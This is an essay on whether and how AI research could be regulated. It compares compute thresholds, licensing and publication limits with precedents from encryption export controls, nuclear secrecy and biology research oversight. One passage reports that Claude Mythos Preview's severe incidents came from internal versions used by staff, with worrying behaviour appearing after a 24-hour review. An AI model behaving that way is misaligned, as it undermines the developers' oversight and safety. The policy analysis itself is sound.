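# Regulating AI research: whether it can be done, and which non-governmental bodies could help

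## What it means to regulate AI research

AI research is the work that produces new methods or knowledge for building artificial intelligence. Regulating it means setting rules about which experiments people may run, which results they may publish, how much computing power they may use, or whether they may do the research at all. Most AI law instead applies when a company sells a system, or when somebody uses one to hire, lend or diagnose. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reviewed the main American and European rules for the most advanced systems and found that duties apply mostly once a system leaves the company. They contrast this with medicine, where a drug company has to file its trial protocols with the regulator before and during testing, and with nuclear power, where American plants have government inspectors on site.

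Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the few companies that train them, called frontier developers. The disputed part of these companies' work is capabilities research, which aims to make systems more capable rather than safer or easier to understand.

### Five stages, and one model that went through them

An AI model goes through roughly five stages: research, training, internal deployment, release and use. DeepSeek-V4, a pair of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through all five, and the company published a good deal about the process.

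In 2024, researchers outside DeepSeek published a technique called hyper-connections, which widens the channel carrying information from one layer of a neural network to the next. It improved results, but large training runs that used it tended to become unstable. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) explained why in *mHC*. The technique mixes the widened channel with a matrix at every layer, and the product of those matrices over many layers could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. They fixed this by requiring each matrix to have no negative entries, and rows and columns that each sum to 1. The product of such matrices has the same property, so the signal stays bounded, and the measured peak amplification fell to about 1.6 times. The team then published the method for anyone to use.

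DeepSeek turned the method into a product by training a model that used it. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A second round of training produced specialist versions for mathematics, coding and other fields, and a single model then learned from all of them.

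Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model in-house. DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4 for their daily coding, and 52% thought it was ready to be their main coding model, while another 39% leaned that way. Release is the next stage, and DeepSeek released V4 for public download on 24 April 2026, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) announced. Use is what outsiders do with the model after release, which DeepSeek cannot see when they run it on their own machines.

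Some AI models are never generally released, so a law that applied only from general release would not cover them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview records that staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. Anthropic later decided against general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work.

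The stages are much harder to separate in practice than in the list. Research can itself involve training. To test their repair, Xie and colleagues trained models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, one of them on a trillion tokens. A strict ban on training would have prevented that work, while a generous exemption for research would have allowed some fairly large training runs. OpenAI's spending also suggests this overlap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research.

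Internal use is also hard to separate from research. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can go from being an experiment to something staff rely on without any single moment that counts as deployment. California's and New York's laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. To the extent that this happens, there is no border between using a model and doing AI research. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company already hands a growing share of development to its models, though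 people still choose most of the goals.

### Computing, algorithms and data

Progress in AI has three main inputs: algorithms, data and computing. Algorithms are the methods, such as the one in the mHC paper, and data is what the model learns from. Computing is the easiest to count. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training measures the size of the run. Because computing can be counted, lawmakers like the compute threshold, a stated number of FLOP above which legal duties apply.

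A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. If a model needs C operations today and methods improve by a factor g each year, an equally able model needs only C/gᵗ after t years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. At the low estimate, a developer could match a model at that threshold three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one twenty-seventh of the computing. At the high estimate, the developer would need only about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year. To keep the limit on ability constant, a government would have to keep lowering the threshold until it applied to computers too small and numerous to monitor.

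Other substitutions have a similar effect. Developers can use computing to generate training data, and Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on text from other models. They can also let a finished model reason for longer on each problem, which improves its performance without a larger training run.

More efficient algorithms can only partly offset a cap on computing. Epoch AI notes that companies short of computing have strong reasons to invent efficient methods, citing DeepSeek as an example, but that testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of computing. A cap on all of a company's computing would therefore also slow its progress on algorithms. A cap on the size of the largest training run would slow it much less, because most experiments are smaller than the cap.

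### The instruments and what they act on

Governments and private bodies have six main instruments, here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Instrument | What it demands | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Work must keep to the funder's terms or lose the money | The project |
| Disclosure | A developer must report its work to an authority or the public | The company |
| Pre-publication review | Somebody checks a result for danger before it appears | The publication |
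| Licensing | Nobody may start without an authority's approval | The company, or a single training run |
| Moratorium | All work of one kind stops for a time | The project, or the computers it needs |
| Criminal ban | Doing the work is an offence | The person |

The severity of a rule is a poor guide to its effect. A funding condition has no effect on a company that pays for its own research, while a disclosure requirement sounds mild but can cover much of a laboratory's internal work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they use only internally. A compute threshold determines who an instrument applies to and is not a separate instrument. The same threshold could mark the point at which a company must report its work or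 the point at which it must stop it.

### Five tests for a rule, and three questions for private bodies

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues judge proposals for AI law by their technical and institutional feasibility. A proposal is technically feasible if the engineering needed to comply with it exists, and institutionally feasible if some agency has the capacity to carry it out. Applying this concern with compliance to research leads to five tests.

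- Definition: can a lawmaker describe the forbidden research so that a scientist knows beforehand whether a project falls under it? The mHC paper is about numerical stability. Nothing in it looks dangerous, and it went straight into a model close to the frontier.
- Detection: can anybody notice a breach? Kwon and Casper describe a circle here. A regulator may have the power to demand a company's code and data on request, but has to know that a hidden system exists before requesting anything.
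- Reach: does the rule bind everyone who matters, including people abroad? DeepSeek puts its own model three to six months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI expects whatever appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.
- Lawfulness: do constitutions and existing statutes allow it? A rule on publications runs into free speech law much sooner than a rule on data centres does.
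- Cost: how much useful research does the rule stop along with the dangerous kind? A method that steadies the training of a hazardous model presumably steadies the training of a medical one.

Private bodies have no police or courts, so three more questions matter for them: what they can withhold from someone who disobeys, what they can inspect, and who pays them. Bank supervisors have power over banks because no bank can operate without a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A scientific journal can refuse a paper, which hurts an academic but may not bother a company. The journal also sees only what authors send it. Guha and colleagues call the independence of outside auditors notoriously difficult to secure, and an auditor who depends on fees from the company under audit has an obvious reason to be lenient.

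### The case against regulating development

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the sceptical view. Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks rules on the use of AI within a country are workable and already under way. He argues, for three reasons, that this success does not carry over to the development of more capable systems.

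The first requirement for regulating AI research is a way to verify compliance. Arms inspectors can find nuclear programmes because these need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials. Biological weapons programmes are harder to detect, though firms that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that AI development leaves no such traces, because the methods are in the open literature, the chips are on sale, and a training run on rented machines looks like the computation for a weather forecast. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer.

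That is true of modest models but much less true of frontier ones. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of these chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all of them. Regulators would therefore have something to inspect for as long as dangerous models need that much hardware. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, but it partly agrees with Koonin and says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

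Koonin's second premise is that states act in their own interest. They keep agreements that demand little of them and abandon the demanding ones, as he thinks the climate treaties show, and AI brings military as well as economic advantage. He argues that open societies would comply visibly while closed ones cheated, so a treaty would mainly restrain the open ones. Barnett offers the START treaties as a counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, which shows that rivals can agree to inspection when both fear the alternative enough. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today.

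The third premise concerns benefits. By giving up nuclear weapons, most countries lost little that their citizens would miss. Giving up better AI means forgoing drugs, diagnoses, harvests and growth, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist the doctors, farmers and software developers who want them. But he conflates existing benefits with future ones. Barnett's scheme would leave existing models running, so most of the benefits already arriving would continue, and the loss would be in future improvements. Those are politically easier to give up because nobody has them yet, though the loss could still be very large.

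Koonin would require frontier developers in the United States to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. This disclosure requirement would cover the development stage. But he rejects the idea that domestic rules or a comprehensive treaty could stop capable AI from being built somewhere.

### The case for acting before release

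The opposing argument starts from the premise that harm can occur before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identified companies' internal use of their own systems as a key source of risk and found that this use was apparently ungoverned. Mythos Preview later provided an example. Nearly all of its severe incidents involved earlier, internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only once staff were using the model, after it had passed the 24-hour review. Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low, so the case shows that problems can begin during internal use but provides little evidence of how severe they could become.

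The next premise is that nobody can reliably recover or destroy every copy of a trained model. The weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and there is no accepted way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few chips rather than tens of thousands. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, because containing one afterwards may be prohibitively hard.

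These two premises support rules on training and internal use. They don't by themselves support rules on research in the narrow sense; the mHC paper, for example, harmed nobody. To justify such rules, Barnett adds another premise, that methods can't be recalled either. Once a more efficient technique is public, every threshold is permanently weaker. Barnett therefore thinks a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would need at least some limits on research, ideally only on work that raises general capabilities.

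Enforcement is the least developed part of the case for such limits. Barnett suggests tracking the researchers who can advance the frontier, currently a fairly small group, and interviewing them regularly about their work. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states may not open classified programmes to inspectors. Interviews would also reveal much less if AI systems come to do most of the research.

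## Cryptography research and the limits set by free speech law

The United States has tried to control computer science research before. From the 1970s to 2000, the government restricted cryptography, the science of making messages unreadable to everyone but the intended recipient. This is the closest precedent for the limits Barnett wants on AI methods, because the government was mostly trying to contain knowledge. Anyone with a computer could use a good encryption algorithm once they had read it.

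### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, did most of the work in advanced cryptography. The government listed encryption as a munition, so nobody could export it without a licence. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the controls covered technical data as well as equipment. Officials applied them to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because a foreigner in the audience might take the information home.

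In the mid-1990s the munitions list still covered most products with keys longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's own standard for civilian use, has 65,536 times as many. Like a compute threshold in AI law, the 40-bit limit was easy to apply because an official only had to check a number. But as computers got faster, 40-bit encryption became easier to break, so the products exempt from the munitions rules became steadily less secure.

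The conflict with academics began with a discovery that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Older systems required the sender and recipient to share a secret key beforehand. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to them, and a matching private key, which is needed to decrypt it. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, an algorithm that made the idea practical.

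*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists several reasons why the government worried about such work. Foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already used, or learn something that endangered American codes. Some American encoding machines then in service dated from soon after the Second World War, and a published breakthrough could shorten their working life.

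The first attempts at control look improvised. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that a planned symposium on cryptography might break the arms export law. His letter gave only his home address, and the agency's director later denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the work. The symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them, and the government took no action.

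The Patent Office also issued secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how his device worked. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them in 1978.

Officials had more control over research funded by government grants. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that pays for academic research, agreed in 1977 to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The foundation funded both, but a new condition in Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any result that might need classifying and to hold back publication for up to sixty days while officials decided.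 Rivest's university, MIT, thought this clause conflicted with its policy and negotiated different wording.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

The NSA also wanted a say over cryptography papers in general. At its request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because the group had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee of five, and was free to ignore the result. The NSA would choose two of the committee's members and the President's science adviser would choose the other three.

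By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It found national security problems in two and reached agreement with the authors in both cases. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

This is decent evidence that pre-publication review can work, but Wallerstein gives reasons to doubt that it would work elsewhere. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewer was an expert user of cryptography, and problem papers were rare. AI research is far larger, and no agency has comparable expertise in it.

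The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through the voluntary review scheme, which could do little about an author who chose not to take part. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, thought that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. He also argued that basic research is hard to distinguish from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. This second objection applies almost unchanged to AI, as the mHC paper shows.

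### The Bernstein and Junger cases

The export rules reached the courts in the 1990s. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and American judges are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Such rules are called prior restraints, and they include rules that require a licence to publish.

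Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, two computer programs and plain English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of these. He sued in February 1995.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes what followed. The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, held in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Just before the second ruling, President Clinton had moved regulation of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules. Patel struck those down in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

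The best-known opinion came on appeal, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), when a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first considered whether source code is expression. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code, a string of zeros and ones. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine directly. She answered that code doesn't lose free speech protection just because it has some practical function, since otherwise the government could censor spoken words once computers could respond to them.

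She then found that the licensing scheme had none of the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires of a censor: a short, fixed deadline, prompt review by a court, and a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds of national security or foreign policy, with no further criteria. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied if they referred the application to the President. No court could review a refusal.

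Fletcher called the holding narrow. She did not say that all software is speech, and she left open how strictly courts should judge a better-designed scheme. In a comment outside the holding, she distinguished encryption products from scientific ideas and wrote that efforts to stop the flow of ideas would appear to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment."

The *Bernstein* opinion, which people often cite as having settled that code is speech, lasted less than five months. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in September 1999. The government then loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue.

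The other case has a firmer legal status. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might have to keep foreign students out of his class. The Commerce Department told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence for an electronic copy containing the same controlled code. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is more functional than expressive.

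In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The opinion was never withdrawn, but it binds only the federal courts of four states. The judges did not strike down the export rules. They sent the case back for review under the amended version and said that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. They wrote that to restrict code, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way."

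No appeal court therefore gave a lasting judgment on whether the export rules were lawful. The government changed the rules twice while *Bernstein* was under way, and commerce probably mattered at least as much as litigation. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American companies were shipping weakened web browsers to foreign customers until the January 2000 rules let them stop. Export licensing survived, and in 2026 the government used export controls against AI models.

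By then, the controls had failed several of the tests for a rule on research. Publication was easy to detect, but the rules covered too little of it. They exempted printed code, so anyone could mail a book abroad and let the recipient scan it, and activists printed encryption code on T-shirts. The controls also did a lot of harm, since the algorithms that hid military messages also protected credit card numbers.

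### Why nuclear secrecy held better

Nuclear weapons research is the main example of more successful control. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material. This information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private scientist with no government funding.

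One reason this held is that nuclear secrets are fairly easy to recognise. The critical mass of uranium-235 or the design of a hydrogen bomb is obviously useful to a bomb-maker, and a single number can matter a great deal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives an example from 1940, before the Act, when physicists who feared a German bomb voluntarily withheld papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property wrongly, gave up on graphite, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

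The other reasons are the physical ones Koonin points to. Someone who learned the secret still couldn't do much with it without scarce materials and large plants, so it is hard to say how much the secrecy itself achieved. It did not stop determined governments, since nine states have nuclear weapons. There are no widely publicised reports of a private group having them, but the scarcity of materials might be enough to explain that.

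The law behind nuclear secrecy is also less secure than its age suggests. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, drawn from public sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, a rare case of an American court forbidding publication in advance. A newspaper then printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

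AI methods mostly lack the first of these advantages, since a paper like the one on mHC contains no obvious secret. For now, the chips and data centres needed for frontier training give AI something like the physical ones. This comparison suggests that a government could control experiments more easily than papers.

### How American law would treat controls on AI research

Mark and Scher examine how American courts would treat a licensing scheme, under which developers would need approval to train or release a model, and a classification scheme for AI research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Mark, a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did the legal analysis as a mentored project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, published it as a starting point.

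Mark and Scher begin with what the First Amendment would cover. Training algorithms are probably protected, because people write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Weights, the numbers training produces, are probably not protected, because people don't use trillions of parameters to communicate with each other. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code. The analogy seems sound, but the Ninth Circuit majority confined its ruling to source code, so no court has endorsed it.

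A classification scheme would face the harder test. Enforcing it against somebody about to publish would require a classic prior restraint, a direct ban on publication, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Under a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. For nuclear weapons, it could point to the bomb's known destructive power. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

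Licensing is easier to defend in court. Courts accept a licensing scheme that affects speech if its standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court and the government must justify a refusal. These are roughly the safeguards the encryption rules lacked. Courts have also upheld rules on what software does, including a requirement that sellers of stock-trading programs register with a regulator. If a judge decided that safety tests restrict the content of a model's output, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even that standard for biological weapons. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less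 confident about loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

Administrative law also limits what agencies can do without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models or classify AI research, so Congress would have to pass a law.

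Even then, the agency might be too slow. A significant rule normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, so the process can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that imply the computing needed for a given ability would fall in that time to between about a half and a fifteenth of its original level. A compute threshold could therefore be badly out of date on the day it took effect. Congress can exempt an agency from these steps, and Mark and Scher recommend that it do so, but rules that restrict science would then receive less outside scrutiny.

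Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, is a smaller obstacle. The government can't take away a company's licence without notice and, usually, a hearing. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Supreme Court required a hearing before Georgia could suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident. In an emergency the government may act before holding a hearing, as when it seizes diseased food. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly when a developer's entitlement begins, and to let licences expire so that nobody acquires a permanent one.

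### Publishing, experimenting and taking the money

These precedents suggest that a research project is easiest to control through its funding and hardest to control through its publications. A funding condition is legally the safest control because the researcher can turn the grant down. MIT's dispute over the sixty-day clause ended in negotiation rather than a lawsuit. But funding conditions would not cover most frontier research, which companies pay for themselves.

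A ban on running certain experiments restricts what people do with computers but leaves them free to describe the idea, so it resembles the rules on working software that courts have upheld. It might still be struck down, because researchers test ideas by running code. Mark and Scher warn that if courts treat AI development as speech, an outright prohibition could come close to a classic prior restraint. A limit on large training runs seems easier to defend than a ban on a subject of study, because an inspector can measure the computing without asking what the researcher hopes to learn.

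A ban on publishing is the legally weakest restriction because it targets the communication of ideas. The best argument for it starts from Judge Thomas Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein*. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to explain things, but thought that exporting encryption code is more like supplying a tool than speaking, because most people want the code for what it does. A government could say the same of a training method that goes from a paper into a frontier model within months. It could also cite the judge in *The Progressive*, who thought that free speech can't require a society to risk its own destruction.

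The best reply is that a publication ban might not work. The Sixth Circuit wanted proof that a restriction would reduce the harm, and an American ban could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing the mHC method in China. The damage to science also starts early. The Ninth Circuit majority found evidence that cryptographers were already censoring themselves for fear of upsetting the licensing officials. For these reasons, a general classification of AI research would probably fail in an American court. A narrow one, limited to results that directly help with something like a biological weapon, would have a much better chance, but it would leave unrestricted nearly all the work that makes AI more capable.

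## Genetic engineering and dangerous virus research

In biology, governments and scientists have mostly restricted experiments, whereas the American encryption rules mostly restricted knowledge. Funders have enforced the biology rules by threatening to withdraw their money. This approach avoids most of the trouble with free speech law, and American biologists have worked under such rules since 1976.

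### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has assembled from more than one organism. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried about what would happen if tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories grow in bulk and that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put the work on hold because he couldn't be certain he and his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

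Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

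The request was narrow, and a molecular biologist could tell from the description whether a planned experiment was on the list. It therefore did well on the test of definition, which is the hardest for most rules on AI research to pass.

The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. They debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume with safeguards. James Watson, Cohen and Boyer voted against the recommendations, although all three had signed the letter that started the process.

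The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the agreed principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, and described four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
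| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severely dangerous organism | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

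Some experiments stayed off limits at every level: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a potentially harmful product.

The participants' cleverest idea was probably to breed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. The statement's drafters also admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria fare in the wild, called the risk levels provisional, and wanted the precautions to be strictest at the beginning.

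### How the NIH guidelines worked

The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in July 1976. Researchers classified each planned experiment, mainly by where the DNA came from and what would carry it, and the class determined a physical containment level from P1 to P4. P1 required ordinary good practice, while P4 required the airlocks and protective clothing that laboratories use for the deadliest germs.

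The class also determined a biological level from EK1 to EK3. EK1 required a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required an altered strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required feeding the strain to animals to confirm its safety.

A committee at the researcher's own institution then checked the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* traces these biosafety committees to the 1976 guidelines. NIH policy requires them to have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Committees that review experiments on people and animals also have outside members, and some universities now review AI projects in a similar way.

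The penalty for disobeying the NIH guidelines was loss of funding. The NIH needed no criminal law because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that receives federal money for recombinant DNA research has to apply the guidelines to all its work of this kind, including projects with other funders. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the field, but none passed, partly because the guidelines seemed to be working. Some municipalities made their own rules.

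In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Jia Yuan Loke, then a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, looked across six cases for the reasons scientists accept such limits. Loke found that self-governance is more likely when the danger is vivid, the field is small, and respected scientists and journals support it. The threat of government action also helps, and a large motive at Asilomar was to avoid regulation by outsiders. Loke acknowledges that six cases, several of them from biology, can't establish much about causes. But the threat of government action fits the history well, since legislators were drafting bills.

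### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and the NIH soon used it. By the early 1980s it had handed more decisions to local committees, cut duplicate reviews and exempted some types of experiment, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. It relaxed the rules mainly because laboratories had done a great deal of recombinant DNA work without the accidents people feared. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes the NIH's national advisory committee as winding down in some ways by 1982, before it took on human gene therapy.

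Scientists also pushed for the change, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how American and European biologists coordinated their efforts to loosen the rules. A revision in December 1978 moved the burden of proof to those who wanted precautions. The people pressing for weaker rules were largely those whose work the rules slowed down. That would be worrying if the evidence had been poor, but in this case they seem to have been right.

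The episode is good evidence that a funder can impose precautions quickly and remove them when they prove unnecessary. It is much weaker evidence that the system could have contained a serious hazard, because the actual hazard turned out to be small. The guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing them. Under the draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), local committees would oversee research on all biohazards, including natural germs, and low-risk work would require less paperwork.

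### Pauses in research on more transmissible viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. The disputed kind makes a germ deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn how a pandemic might start or to prepare vaccines. The worst outcome of this work would be far more harmful than anything that happened with recombinant DNA, and scientists still disagree about how likely it is.

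The dispute began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. In January 2012, H5N1 researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The American government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and other germs in February 2013, weeks after the pause ended, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

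The second pause came from the government, which in 2014 stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. The NIH lifted the ban in December 2017 but required an extra review before any final decision to fund such work, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

Extra review only helps if people agree on which experiments need it. In 2022 a team at Boston University put a gene from the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus into a strain from early in the pandemic, to find out why Omicron causes milder disease. The NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. The Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain. But it was more lethal than Omicron, so whether the team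 had made a virus more dangerous depends on which parent strain is the baseline.

In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more experiments but dropped parts of an earlier, broader proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, gave the new policy an A minus. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), he found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

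### The American prohibition of 2026

That policy had barely taken effect when, in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and to write stricter rules. The NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put the order into practice that June. The agency ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

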